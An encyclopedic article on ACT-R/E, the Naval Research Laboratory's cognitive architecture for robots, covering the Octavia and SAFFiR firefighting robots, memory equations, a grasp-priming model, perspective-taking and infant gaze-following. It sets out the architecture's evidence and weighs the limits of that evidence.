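# ACT-R/E and cognitive robotics at the US Naval Research Laboratory

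## The laboratory, its robots and the reason for modelling people

ACT-R/E, short for Adaptive Character of Thought-Rational/Embodied, is a computer model of human thinking that runs on robots. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, D.C., developed it from ACT-R, a program that the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues designed to reproduce how people perform in psychology experiments, including their errors. The Navy's version adds three-dimensional space and a body that moves. As well as helping the robot do its own job, ACT-R/E simulates the person working next to it, so that the robot can predict what that person will see, forget or wrongly believe.

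The work comes from the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI), a branch of the laboratory's Information Technology Division that dates from 1981, according to the Naval Research Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence*. ACT-R/E belongs to Intelligent Systems, one of the center's four sections. Its subjects include robotics, spatial cognition, procedural errors, and how people recover from interruptions, according to the Naval Research Laboratory's *Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI)*. Many of these are psychology subjects, and they explain much of what the group chose to build.

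J. Gregory Trafton, a cognitive scientist, already headed the section in 2010, and George Mason University's undated profile, *Greg Trafton*, lists him in the same post. The group's main paper, *ACT-R/E* (Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, 2013), describes the architecture and the models built on it. The Office of Naval Research funded the work. Laura Hiatt, the second author, now leads the center's separate Adaptive Systems Section and co-chairs the steering committee of the HRI (human-robot interaction) conference for 2024 to 2027. Sangeet Khemlani, another author, took a full-time post at the laboratory in February 2014 (Khemlani, 2014, *Congrats to…me!*). He was still at NCARAI when he wrote *From Pixel to Percept* (2026), on software that detects when one object in a video is pursuing another. Alan Schultz, also an author, was director of NCARAI in 2014. Anthony Harrison worked on the spatial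 side of the architecture and on the robots, and Magdalena Bugajska worked on the earlier models of perspective-taking and hide and seek.

### From Coyote to Octavia

The earliest robot in this line of work was Coyote, a Nomad 200, a drum-shaped research robot on wheels. The Naval Research Laboratory's *A Timeline of NRL's Autonomous Systems Research* (2011) records that Coyote placed first in technical achievement at a 1997 robot competition, where it had to serve hors d'oeuvres at a conference reception. The researchers needed it to move through a crowd without intimidating anyone and to deal with people in a noisy room. Coyote later played hide and seek with visitors to the laboratory. The researchers were also thinking of military searches for people who hide on purpose, such as snipers. The laboratory dates the hide-and-seek work to 2003 and ACT-R/E to 2008, but Trafton and colleagues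 call the hide-and-seek program an ACT-R/E model, so they apply the name to some work older than the architecture.

In the mid-2000s the group also worked with NASA on Robonaut, a humanoid robot that the agency's Johnson Space Center built to handle tools alongside astronauts. Two workers who look at the same tools from different sides need perspective-taking, the ability to work out what another person can see or how a scene looks from where that person stands.

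The MDS (Mobile, Dexterous, Social) robots came next. A group under Cynthia Breazeal at MIT's Media Lab designed them, as MIT News reported when MIT showed its own example, Nexi. The Naval Research Laboratory had three, Octavia, Lucas and Isaac, named after the novelist Octavia Butler, the film director George Lucas and the novelist Isaac Asimov.

Octavia has a humanoid head, arms and hands on a two-wheeled base like a Segway. Xitome Design, a company spun out of MIT, built the head and arms, and Trafton's team supplied the rest, including three computers and the software. New Atlas' *US Navy introduces 'Octavia' robot to public* lists a color camera in each eye, four microphones in the head, and laser and infrared rangefinders. One program tracks the position and angle of a face from up to ten feet away, while others detect nods, head shakes and arm positions. The Navy first showed Octavia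 to the public at New York's Fleet Week in 2010. It could recite facts about itself there, but Trafton said its language software was not yet good enough for a full conversation.

The team gave the robot a white face with moving eyebrows, eyelids, eyes and mouth so that sailors could tell when it had not understood an order without having to look at a screen. It can raise an eyebrow or tilt its head to show confusion. Trafton told Fox News, in *Octavia the Android, a Real-Life Rosie the Robot*, that without such cues "you're basically interacting with a wooden post". In Defense Media Network's *Shipboard Firefighting Robots Being Developed*, he also said that a robot with a calm expression can help to steady people in a crisis, but he cited no experiment for this expectation. The claim that the robot can show confusion is easier to believe, because it only requires that people can read the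 face.

### Fighting fires, in the laboratory and on a ship

Firefighting became Octavia's best-known task. KPBS's *New Robots Could Put Out Deadly Fires on Navy Ships (Video)* (2012) included the laboratory's film of it in April, and the group took a video to a robotics conference in Portugal in October. *Fighting fires with human robot teams* (Martinson, Lawson and colleagues, 2012) describes that video, in which a human team leader guides the robot to the fire by speech and gesture.

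In the laboratory's description of its film, preserved in Patexia's *Firefighting robot created by Naval Research Laboratory*, the robot first identifies its teammate by voice and appearance. The teammate tells it roughly where the fire is before it enters the compartment. Two infrared cameras then locate the heat, and the robot aims a stream of compressed air and water from a backpack. Ackerman (2012), in *IROS 2012 Octavia Helps Humans Fight Fires*, observed that the project was less about putting out the fire than about how the robot and its partner get to that point. He also noted that the project assumed the human would stay calm and logical. This criticism is fair, because the group's case for modelling people rests on the fact that they make mistakes.

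The laboratory presented Octavia as a research platform rather than a future crew member. A robot on wheels would not get far on a ship with ladders and raised door sills, so the Navy turned to a walking humanoid, the Shipboard Autonomous Firefighting Robot (SAFFiR), which Virginia Tech developed. NCARAI's part was to write the software that would let SAFFiR work naturally with human firefighters. *NRL Designs Robot for Shipboard Firefighting* (McKinney, 2012) gave September 2013 as the date for a trial on the ex-USS Shadwell, a decommissioned ship that the Navy uses for fire tests.

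The trial came more than a year late. Parry (2014) reported in *NRL Autonomy Lab Hosts Shipboard Fire Robotics Consortium* that by March 2014 the laboratory had demonstrated its interaction software and cognitive models on its own premises, but the team still had to integrate the interaction software with SAFFiR. That November, SAFFiR walked across uneven floors on the Shadwell, found overheated equipment with thermal imaging and put out a small fire with a hose. Researchers gave it its instructions from a computer console, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Making Sailors 'SAFFiR'* (2015).

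In the Navy's demonstrations, Octavia took directions from a person by voice and gesture in a laboratory, and a different robot, instructed from a console, put out a fire on a ship. The Navy's accounts do not describe these abilities combined, or either robot in service with a crew. By October 2021, newer prototypes had replaced the original program, but they were not yet ready for experiments, according to the U.S. Navy's *Shipboard Autonomous Firefighting Robot (SAFFIR)* (2021).

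### Three ways to treat a fallible teammate

If a sailor with orders to close a valve walks straight past it, a robot that assumes people know what they are doing will follow along and leave the valve open. A robot that queries every departure from the plan will ask about the valve, but also about the detour around a wet floor and the pause to tie a bootlace. A robot with a model of the sailor's memory could consider that the order came ten minutes ago and that a phone call followed it, conclude that the sailor has probably forgotten, and tell the sailor so.

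Trafton and colleagues argue for this last approach. In their view, most existing robot architectures assume that humans are "perfect autonomous agents", whereas even highly trained people get tired, forget things and make mistakes. Their argument depends on their further claim that people err in predictable ways. If human mistakes were random, a model of the person would not help a robot judge when to speak up.

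They cite evidence against both of the simpler policies, but only some of it involves robots. To support the claim that a robot which always trusts its partner lets more team errors through, they cite Ratwani and Trafton's studies of people who forget the last step of a procedure, which used an eye tracker to catch the slip and involved no robot. They support the claim that people learn to ignore constant reminders with a 2000 study by Diaper and Waelend of people ignoring graphics on web pages, which is quite different from ignoring a machine that asks questions aloud. The most direct support comes from the group's own experiment, in which people watched videos of robots following all three policies and judged the one that modelled its partner to be the most natural and intelligent.

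Modelling the person is better than the alternatives only if the model is accurate. In the valve example, if the model predicts forgetting too often, the robot goes back to giving needless reminders, and if it predicts forgetting too rarely, the valve stays open. The robot must also allow for the possibility that the sailor walked past the valve for a good reason that the robot has no information about. The models' accuracy therefore has to be tested on each task.

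Trafton and colleagues want human-like thinking in only some parts of a robot. To find its own way around, a robot should use the best mapping algorithm available. But that algorithm does not help explain why people systematically think they are closer to landmarks than they are, and a robot that works with people may need to know about this error. The researchers also say that a robot looking for victims in a burning building would benefit from knowing where frightened people, with their human limits, are likely to go for shelter.

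### What a cognitive architecture is

A cognitive architecture is a program that implements a general theory of how the mind works. It specifies, for example, how memories fade and how long it takes to recall one. A cognitive model is a program that runs on the architecture and simulates how a person does a particular task. The architecture stays the same across tasks, and the modeller supplies the knowledge each task needs.

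An architecture like ACT-R is a full programming language, so a modeller could write a program in it to reproduce any results that a computer can produce. For that reason, Trafton and colleagues accept that there is currently no way to evaluate the architecture as a whole. They instead compare individual models with data from people, and treat success across many models as indirect support for the architecture.

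ACT-R divides the mind into modules, each of which handles one faculty, such as vision or memory. A module may do a lot of processing internally, but it passes results to the rest of the system through a buffer, which holds only as much as the system can use at one moment. A chunk is a single fact or percept stored in memory. A production is an if-then rule that fires when its conditions match the buffers' contents.

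Trafton and colleagues explain how the parts work together with the example of meeting someone, here called Ruth, at a party and trying to remember her name later. At the introduction, the model stores linked chunks for her face, voice, clothes and name, and rehearses the name a few times. An hour later she walks up again. The goal buffer now holds the aim of greeting her, and the visual buffer holds her face. Those contents match a production, which might be that if the goal is to greet someone and the name is missing, the model requests a name that goes with this face from memory. Memory puts the most available matching chunk into its own buffer. If that chunk is "Ruth", another production fires and the model greets her by name.

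The model can also fail in ways most people will recognize. ACT-R represents a memory's availability as a number called activation, which falls as time passes without rehearsal. After a long enough gap, the model retrieves no name at all. If Ruth looks like another guest, or the model met the two of them at about the same time, it may retrieve the other woman's name. Forgetting and mixing people up need no special rules, because both follow from the way memory works in the architecture. This is useful for a robot, which can run the same model for a human teammate to estimate whether the teammate still remembers.

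### Why ACT-R and not Soar

The best-known alternative to ACT-R is Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created and which also works through if-then rules and several kinds of memory. Its designers aim to produce human-level intelligence from a modest set of building blocks. Trafton and colleagues judged that Soar was concerned more with what a mind can do than with reproducing the fine detail of how people do it, and so was "less suited to predicting people's errors and limitations". This would hardly matter for a robot that only had to be capable, but a robot that has to guess when its partner has forgotten an order will guess wrong if its architecture retains more than a person would.

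Researchers had compared ACT-R with human data for decades, covering reaction times and errors as well as successes. But it was poorly suited to robots because its designers built it to match experiments that people do at a computer. The simulated person could see only what was on a screen, and had two hands to work a keyboard, a mouse and a joystick. Soar could already run on robots, but Trafton's group chose ACT-R because it gave a better account of human limits, and they had to adapt it to a robot's body themselves.

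## How ACT-R/E works

### One cycle

ACT-R/E works in short cycles. Suppose a robot's goal is to hand a cup to a teammate. Software outside the architecture picks out a cup in the camera image, and the visual module puts a chunk for it into the visual buffer. The procedural module holds rules called productions and compares their conditions with the buffers' current contents. Two productions might match, one for reaching for the cup and one for asking the teammate whether it is the right cup. Each production has a utility, a learned estimate of how useful it will be. The architecture adds a little random noise to each utility and fires the production with the higher total, so the robot usually does what has worked best and occasionally tries the alternative.

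A rule that fires can change the chunk in a buffer, clear the buffer, or send a module a request, such as to retrieve a memory or move a hand. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) gives the example of a child who has just learned to count. The goal buffer holds the number the child has reached, say three, and the retrieval buffer holds the fact that four comes after three. One rule matches both buffers, changes the number in the goal buffer to four, and requests the fact about what comes after four from memory. Once that fact is in the retrieval buffer, the same rule can fire again.

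A production rule takes about 50 milliseconds to fire, and no other rule can fire in that time. The modules can all work at once, but each buffer holds only one chunk. In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues describe an experiment in which people separately practised pressing a key to show where something appeared and classifying a tone aloud. They averaged 279 milliseconds on the first task and 445 on the second, and 283 and 456 when they did both together. An ACT-R model gave nearly the same result, because identifying a tone takes longer than detecting a position, so the two tasks rarely need a rule to fire at the same moment. When they do, the architecture predicts a delay of up to 50 milliseconds. Other researchers later found some interference even in well-practised people, though their analysis favoured a figure of 20 to 40 milliseconds.

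### How the model remembers and forgets

A robot that wants to know whether its teammate still remembers an order depends mainly on the equations for activation. In the standard form that Anderson and colleagues give, with the noise written out, the activation of chunk *i* is

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji} + \varepsilon$$

$B_i$ is the base-level activation, which depends on the chunk's past use. The sum is the boost the chunk gets from the current context, known as spreading activation, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The base level is

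$$B_i = \ln\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k^{-d}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of times the model has used the chunk, $t_k$ is the number of seconds since the $k$th use, and $d$ is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. Each use leaves a trace that fades quickly at first and then more slowly, and the traces add up. Anderson and Lael Schooler arrived at this formula by studying how often things recur in the world. They found that it tracks the log odds that a person will need an item again, given when it came up before.

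In the context term, each $j$ is an item in the buffers that acts as a cue. $W_j$ is its share of attention, which is one third if there are three cues. $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the link from the cue to the chunk and equals $S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$, where $\text{fan}_j$ is the number of facts linked to the cue and $S$ is a constant, often about 2. A cue linked to many facts therefore helps less in recalling any one of them. In an experiment by Pirolli and Anderson, people spent ten days learning to recognize sentences, such as one about a hippie in a park. They were slower when the person or place appeared in three sentences instead of one, and practice reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it. The model's times correlated with theirs at 0.986. The researchers fitted two numbers to the data, but these only set the scale and so could not have produced the correlation.

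Two more equations turn activation into behaviour:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A_i - \tau)/s}} \qquad\qquad T_i = F e^{-A_i}$$

$P_i$ is the probability that the model retrieves the chunk. Here $A_i$ excludes the noise, since $s$ already sets its size. $\tau$ is the threshold activation must exceed. $T_i$ is the time a successful retrieval takes, and $F$ is a scaling factor in seconds.

In this example, the chunk is a goal that the model last used a minute ago. The decay rate is 0.5, the threshold is −1.5 and the noise is 0.3. The table shows the chance that the model recalls the goal with and without an extra use or a cue. In the last two rows, the cue is one of three items in the context, and $S$ is 2.

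| History of the goal | Activation before noise | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Used once, 60 seconds ago | −2.05 | 14% |
| Used 60 and 62 seconds ago | −1.36 | 61% |
| Used once, with a cue linked only to this goal | −1.38 | 60% |
| Used once, with a cue linked to three facts | −1.75 | 31% |

One extra rehearsal makes recall more than four times as likely. A good cue helps almost as much, but a reminder that could refer to several jobs helps much less. Retrieval times follow from the same numbers. Anderson and colleagues report that $F$ is about $0.35e^{\tau}$ across many models, so a chunk at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds to retrieve. The goal in the second row would take about 0.3 seconds.

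These percentages depend heavily on the settings. If the threshold were −2 instead of −1.5, the chance in the first row would be 46% rather than 14%. Anderson and colleagues say noise usually stays near 0.4, but the threshold has varied a lot from model to model. Researchers also disagree about the decay rate. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) lists three definitions from the ACT-R literature. In one, the rate is constant. In the other two, it depends on earlier uses of the memory, so that cramming helps less than practice spread over time. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) uses a default of 0.35 for items in working memory, and also tests a version in which items decay faster when there are more of them. A robot could make different predictions about the same teammate depending on whose settings it used.

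Utilities change with experience. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, give the rule for updating them after a reward, shown here with one sign corrected:

$$U_{\text{new}} = U_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(R - \Delta t - U_{\text{old}})$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\Delta t$ is the number of seconds between the rule's firing and the reward, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If a rule starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.2, and a reward of 10 arrives two seconds after the rule fires, its utility rises to 1.6. A second identical reward takes it to 2.88, and with more of them it approaches 8. (In the printed version the bracket has the opposite sign. This must be a slip, since a rule would then lose utility when it earned more than expected.) The noise matters for learning too. Without it, a rule that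 starts with a low utility would never fire and so could never earn a reward, and the group's model of how infants learn to follow a gaze depends on such a rule.

### Why ordinary ACT-R could not run a robot

These equations don't require a body, but ACT-R was hard to use on a robot because it was restricted to a screen and a keyboard. Its visual module records an object's location as a pair of screen coordinates and assumes that the head and eyes stay still. Trafton and colleagues point out that this makes it nearly impossible to represent one object hiding another, or a scene looking different from someone else's position.

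Movement is just as restricted. The simulated hands accept one command at a time. The architecture does not track joints, and it estimates how long a movement takes with Fitts's law, which uses the distance to a target and the target's size. It also stores no chunks for the movements it commands, so a model that has just pressed a key cannot remember that movement, refine it or associate it with an object.

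Researchers elsewhere had used extra code to let ACT-R drive cars and robots (Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury, *ACT-R*, 2019). The Naval Research Laboratory's group also wanted to model how people think about the space around them.

### What the group changed

ACT-R/E adds two modules for space, both derived from ACT-R/S, a spatial extension of ACT-R that Anthony Harrison and Christian Schunn developed in the early 2000s. The configural module represents the layout of a place for navigation. A model that attends to two landmarks can work out where it is relative to them, and can recognize the spot and return to it later. It can also imagine the layout shifted or turned, as people must when they hold a map the wrong way round or work out how a room looks from the other side.

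The manipulative module represents objects close enough to grasp. It encodes each object's direction and distance from the body, its orientation, and its shape, which is built from simple solids such as blocks and cylinders. A model can simulate moving or turning these objects. The module also registers which way a person's head is pointing, and the gaze-following model uses this information.

The group changed vision so that locations are retinotopic, meaning positions in the eye's field of view rather than on a screen. Attention now attaches to an object instead of a location, which makes it easier to reason about partly hidden objects. The visual system also receives a signal before the eyes, head or torso move. When a robot turns its head to the left, everything in the image slides to the right, and without the signal a model could not distinguish this from a room full of moving objects.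 With the signal, the robot can keep track of someone walking past while the robot itself is moving.

ACT-R/E replaces ACT-R's model of hands at a keyboard with a model of the body that researchers can configure to match a particular robot. The MDS robot's head, neck and eyes have 18 degrees of freedom, and its four-fingered hand has 11 more. Parts that do not conflict can move at the same time. A cognitive model can also check the state of particular muscles, which provides limited information about what the body is doing.

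The architecture leaves low-level vision and movement to other software. In 2010 the group's robot identified objects with a program that tracks printed markers and used a separate tracker for faces, so ACT-R/E received the label "cup" with the recognition already done. Its theory of perception begins after that step. It can be used to predict that a person will forget a cup, but it is little help in predicting whether the person would mistake the cup for a bowl in bad light. The spatial modules are, by design, less accurate than the mapping algorithms that robots normally use.

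### How seeing a cup prepares the hand

ACT-R/E's most ambitious change is to the link between perception and movement. In ordinary ACT-R, perception can affect movement only through rules that the modeller has written. ACT-R/E also lets activation spread between the two. When a model attends to an object, the architecture automatically links the percept to a chunk for the object's meaning. Movements have chunks too, so after enough experience with cups, seeing a cup should make the right grip quicker to retrieve.

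*Cognition for action* (Harrison and Trafton, 2010) tested this idea against an experiment that the psychologists Tucker and Ellis published in 2001. People saw large and small objects and had to report whether each was natural or man-made by squeezing with the whole hand or pinching with finger and thumb. The object's size was irrelevant to the task, but people were about 10 milliseconds faster and made fewer errors when the required grip matched the one they would use to pick the object up.

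In the model, each answer took three retrievals from memory: what the object was, which grip went with its category, and the command for that grip. The instructions activated the command for the correct grip, and the sight of the object activated the command for the grip that suited it. If these were the same command, it received activation from both sources and the model retrieved it faster. If not, the two commands competed, and noise sometimes caused the model to retrieve the wrong one.

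Harrison and Trafton ran the model 1,000 times. It matched the reaction times closely, with an R² of 0.99 and a typical error of about 3 milliseconds, though that error is nearly a third of the size of the effect. It fit the error rates less well, with an R² of 0.88. People made mistakes on about 3.5% of the trials where the grips matched, while the model made none. Harrison and Trafton attributed this to switching off the part of memory that changes with use, and said that fitting the errors properly would have required seven more parameters.

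The researchers also supplied the links between objects and grips. They proposed that people form such links by repeatedly seeing and handling an object, but this learning was still under investigation. The study therefore supports the claim that existing links could produce the effect, but it does not show whether a robot could learn them this way. It also does not address objects that a person has never handled.

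They then ran the model on an MDS robot. Its motors were too slow to show a difference of 10 milliseconds, so the researchers drastically slowed the model's memory until priming saved about half a second. This made the effect visible on video but added no evidence about people.

Psychologists had used results like Tucker and Ellis's to argue that thinking is rooted in the body rather than in abstract symbols. Harrison and Trafton's model is a counterexample to the strong form of that argument, because it uses an abstract symbol for the object to carry activation from the eye to the hand.

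### Putting ACT-R inside a robot's own software

In ACT-R/E, the cognitive architecture controls the robot's sensors and motors. Scheutz, Harris and Schermerhorn (2013), in *Systematic Integration of Cognitive and Robotic Architectures*, argue that this is risky for a working robot. If every action has to wait for a production rule to fire, a robot can start picking up a mug on time but cannot react quickly enough to catch it if it slips. It might also hit an obstacle while still reasoning about the best way around it.

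Scheutz and colleagues prefer to make ACT-R one component of a separate robot architecture, DIARC. The robot's software sends ACT-R a short list of recognized objects and carries out the actions ACT-R requests, but it can reject a request or act on its own in an emergency. This reduces ACT-R's control, since it may lack information about some of the robot's actions and issue commands that conflict with them. Scheutz and colleagues also thought it awkward to express a robot's movements as hand movements at a keyboard, so they gave ACT-R new buffers for obstacles and driving commands.

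They tested the combination on a wheeled robot with a laser rangefinder, which explored an office among tables, chairs and people without hitting anything or getting stuck. They made no measurements. They had turned off DIARC's obstacle avoidance so that ACT-R would be in full control. The trial showed that the connection worked but did not test the fast reflexes that were the main reason for choosing this design.

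Scheutz and colleagues accept that putting the cognitive architecture in charge may be better for reproducing human performance, provided exact timing is not critical. That fits the NRL group's reason for modelling people, though a robot in a burning compartment also needs reflexes. The two approaches can be combined. Harrison helped Scheutz's team connect a Java version of ACT-R to DIARC, and the team suggested giving a robot a second cognitive architecture just to simulate its teammate, using whatever the teammate could see and hear as input.

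### Can anyone test an architecture?

Nobody can test ACT-R/E as a whole, so Trafton's group tests it at several levels. The researchers compare each component with human data, then compare models that use several components together with human data, and then ask whether the architecture can cover more situations and abilities with few mechanisms. As part of this testing, they run models on robots, because the physical world is less tidy than a simulation.

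Another objection remains even when a theory is tested at several levels, and it applies to individual models as well. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler argue that a good fit to the data proves little when a theory has adjustable parameters, because the theory might have fitted almost any result. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, and whether the data are precise enough to exclude them. Roberts and Pashler could find no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

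In the priming study, for example, Harrison and Trafton set six numbers by hand and compared the model with four average reaction times and four error rates. One of the six was the amount of activation that spreads from the visual buffer, which they raised from its default of zero to 0.3. If Tucker and Ellis had found no effect, the default would have fitted that result too. But the settings could not easily have produced the opposite effect, with matching grips slower, and Harrison and Trafton report that the overall pattern holds across a range of other values.

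In one follow-up experiment, a harder test for the model, Tucker and Ellis removed the object from view just as a tone signaled which grip to use. People were still faster with the matching grip. ACT-R predicts no such advantage, because activation from the visual buffer stops as soon as the object disappears and the model needs at least 50 milliseconds to process the tone before it can look for a grip. Harrison and Trafton acknowledged this and suggested that activation might fade gradually instead. Vanpaemel (2020) argues in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* that a good fit is persuasive only if the theory could plausibly have failed. ACT-R failed this test, and the failure identified a specific assumption to change.

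Better statistics would help with part of the problem. Stocco and colleagues looked at 15 journal papers on ACT-R from the preceding two years and found that none evaluated its models by likelihood, the probability that a model would produce exactly the observed data. Most relied on correlations or average error. Likelihood lets researchers combine reaction times and errors in one score and makes it easier to compare rival models fairly.

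The group's best answer to Roberts and Pashler is the range of tasks its models cover, but this answer holds only to the extent that the models use the same parameter settings. A decay rate of 0.5 that works for many tasks is hard to dismiss as a lucky choice. However, the priming model used a noise value of 0.06, while the usual value is about 0.4, and each such adjustment for a new task gives the modeller another chance to fit the data.

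## Working out what another person can see

### How often people need it

Trafton's group studied tapes of two astronauts training for an assembly job on the International Space Station. The astronauts worked underwater in a NASA tank while a ground controller watched on video and gave them directions. Schultz (2007), in *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, reports that over about 4,000 utterances, the speakers changed their frame of reference roughly every other utterance, so that directions were given relative to something different. About 25% of the time, someone had to take another person's perspective or get that person to take theirs.

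In one sentence, the controller told an astronaut to look for a handrail "by your right hand, almost straight nadir". "By your right hand" is relative to the astronaut's body, while "nadir" means toward the Earth, whichever way the astronaut is facing. Schultz counted five changes of reference frame in that sentence.

These figures come from three people doing one kind of job. Floating workers also have less of a shared up and down than sailors on a deck, so the rate aboard a ship might be lower. People may also talk differently to robots. Sofge, Perzanowski and colleagues (2004), in *Cognitive Tools for Humanoid Robots in Space*, cite an experiment in which people directing a robot consistently used the robot's point of view, even when it was facing them. That habit would make "left" and "right" easier for the robot to interpret, but it would not help with objects hidden from the speaker,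 who cannot allow for something they don't know is there.

### Which wrench?

Suppose an astronaut says "Pass me the wrench" to a robot. The astronaut can see one wrench, but the robot can see two, because something blocks the astronaut's view of the second. Schultz notes that a person in the robot's place would probably pass the wrench that both of them can see. The group wrote two programs that make the same choice. *Collaborating with Humanoid Robots in Space*, by Sofge, Bugajska and colleagues, describes how each program handled a version of the task with two cones.

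One program used ACT-R/S, the spatial extension of ACT-R. ACT-R/S stores vectors from the model's position to the visible sides of each object, in a buffer that can hold several objects at once. When the model moves, it updates the vectors by adding or subtracting the movement. It can also do this for a simulated walk to where the speaker stands, to work out what the scene looks like from there.

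In the example below, the speaker stands four meters in front of the robot and faces it. To get the speaker's view, the model subtracts four meters from each forward distance and then rotates the coordinates 180 degrees.

| Object | From the robot | From the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Cone A | 2 m ahead, 1 m left | 2 m ahead, 1 m right |
| Cone B | 2 m ahead, 1 m right | 2 m ahead, 1 m left |
| Screen | 3 m ahead, 0.5 m left | 1 m ahead, 0.5 m right |

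The screen is halfway between the speaker and cone A, so the speaker cannot see that cone. If the speaker asks for the cone "in front of me", both cones fit the words, but the speaker can see only cone B. In Sofge and colleagues' sample rule, the robot takes a cone only if the cone's chunk records that the speaker can see it. This program ran only in simulation.

The other program used Polyscheme, a cognitive architecture designed by Nicholas Cassimatis. Polyscheme combines several reasoning programs, called specialists, that represent things in different ways. For example, one keeps a map of where objects are, and another applies rules about physical causes. The specialists can all work on a simulated "world", which might be the past, the future, a hypothetical situation or the present scene from another position. The modeller supplies strategies for choosing which worlds to simulate. For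 this problem, the strategy was to simulate the scene from a person's point of view whenever that person did something.

When the robot hears "go to the cone", it can see two cones. Polyscheme tries out hypothetical worlds until it finds one that fits what the speaker can see. The speaker can see only one of the cones, so "the cone" must mean that one. The group put this reasoning on Robonaut, and Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues (2005) report in *Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots* that a working robot solved a series of such problems using the same frames of reference as the astronauts.

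Sofge and colleagues thought that ACT-R/S would have more trouble with large simulations but had far more psychological evidence behind it. That evidence matters little in the wrench example, because a robot with an ordinary map could draw a straight line from the astronaut's eyes to each wrench and make the same choice without any theory of human thinking. Such a theory becomes more useful when a person may know about something they can't see. If the astronaut had put the second wrench behind the panel an hour earlier, the robot would need to estimate whether the astronaut still remembered it.

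The robot could also ask for clarification. *Perspective-taking with robots* (Trafton, Schultz and colleagues, 2005) reports two studies in which, when a request was ambiguous to the robot, people preferred it either to ask or to take their perspective and act. An occasional question therefore seems acceptable, but a robot whose partners talked like the astronauts might have to ask very often.

There is some evidence that perspective-taking also saves time. In a user study reported in *The impact of adding perspective-taking to spatial referencing during human–robot interaction*, people found objects faster when the robot described the objects' locations from the user's point of view. That study tested a different method from the Navy's. In *Perspective taking in robots*, Fischer (2019) criticized earlier approaches for working only in known, artificial environments. This limitation applied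 to the Navy group's robots, which recognized objects by colored or printed markers.

### Learning to follow a gaze

To work out what someone can see, a robot must first work out where that person is looking. Toward the end of their first year, infants learn to follow another person's gaze. In *An embodied model of infant gaze-following*, Trafton, Fransen and colleagues modelled how infants might learn this and compared the model with a 1998 experiment by the psychologists Corkum and Moore.

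That experiment tested 63 infants, 21 in each of three age groups: 6–7, 8–9 and 10–11 months. Each infant sat on a parent's lap facing an experimenter, with a toy on a turntable to either side. Once the infant looked at her, the experimenter turned to look at one of the toys for seven seconds. For the first four trials, the toys did nothing. For the next four, the toy she looked at lit up and rotated regardless of where the infant looked. In up to 20 further trials, it did so only if the infant looked at it too. At the start, only the oldest group reliably did better than the roughly 50% accuracy expected from looking at random. After training, the middle group did too, while the youngest improved only slightly.

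The model begins each trial by looking at the caregiver until it gets used to the face, which the researchers represent as being able to recall it from memory. Two rules then compete. The rule that a young model favors picks any object in view at random and looks at it. The gaze-following rule works in three steps:

1. The configural module gives the caregiver's distance and position, and the manipulative module gives the direction of the caregiver's head.
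2. The visual module searches outward from the head along that direction.
3. The model looks at the first object it finds on the line.

If the model and the caregiver end up looking at the same object, the model receives a small reward, which stands for something like a smile. Random looking earns the reward half the time with two toys and a fifth of the time with five. Gaze-following earns it more often, but it starts with a low utility and seldom gets a chance to fire. By ACT-R's standard formula, the chance that a rule beats a single competitor is approximately

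$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\Delta U/(\sqrt{2}\,s)}}$$

where $\Delta U$ is how far the rule's utility lags behind the competitor's and $s$ is the noise, which the researchers set at 0.5. A rule that lags by 2 fires about 6% of the time. Each reward then narrows the gap. Once the two rules are level, gaze-following fires half the time, and if it gets 2 ahead it fires 94% of the time. The change from random looking to following can therefore be fairly quick, even though the model learns in the same way throughout.

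The researchers gave the model 80 seconds of simulated practice to represent the youngest group, three minutes for the middle group and six minutes for the oldest. They then put it through Corkum and Moore's procedure. The fit had an R² of .95, and all six of the model's averages, before and after training at each age, fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the infants' scores. (The researchers also give a typical error, or RMSD, of 0.3. This can't be in percentage points, because an R² of .95 with scores this far apart requires larger misses.)

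The researchers had a lot of freedom over the model's scores before training because they chose the practice times. Nobody knows how many times a real infant tries to follow a gaze, as they acknowledge, so no independent figure limits the choice. The scores after training are a better test, because the model had to reach them through the same trials as the infants. The model for the middle group improved with training, as those infants did. According to the researchers, its gaze-following rule had already gained enough utility for a few rewarded trials to raise it above that of random looking, whereas the youngest infants had not yet had enough experience.

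Group averages also don't show how any one infant learns. In the model, every infant improves gradually with experience. But a group could average 60% because every infant follows a gaze slightly more often than chance, or because a few always follow it and the rest look at random.

Other learning mechanisms may work equally well. Deak and colleagues describe simulations in which a very simple learning agent picked up many of the ways infants shift attention when its input copied real parents' behavior. Rewards and a well-structured environment may therefore explain much of the result, whether or not the learner has ACT-R's modules.

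A new prediction would be stronger evidence than another good fit. Trafton and colleagues predict that infants of six months or even younger could learn to follow a gaze if they had the patience for enough practice. A prediction from a rival robot model has already been tested. Nagai, Asada and Hosoda's robot learned to follow a gaze sideways before up and down, and *Infants learn to follow gaze in stages* describes an eye-tracking test of whether children do the same. Six-month-olds followed neither kind of gaze, and children of 12 and 18 months followed only the sideways kind, as the robot's learning suggested. Trafton's group had criticized an earlier model by Nagai and colleagues as psychologically implausible, partly because it needed so much training data.

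### From gaze to perspective

The researchers said the gaze-following model had "no true perspective-taking ability at all". It used the direction of the head as the direction of the eyes, so it would get the direction wrong when someone glanced sideways without turning their head. It also could not follow a gaze to anything outside its own field of view.

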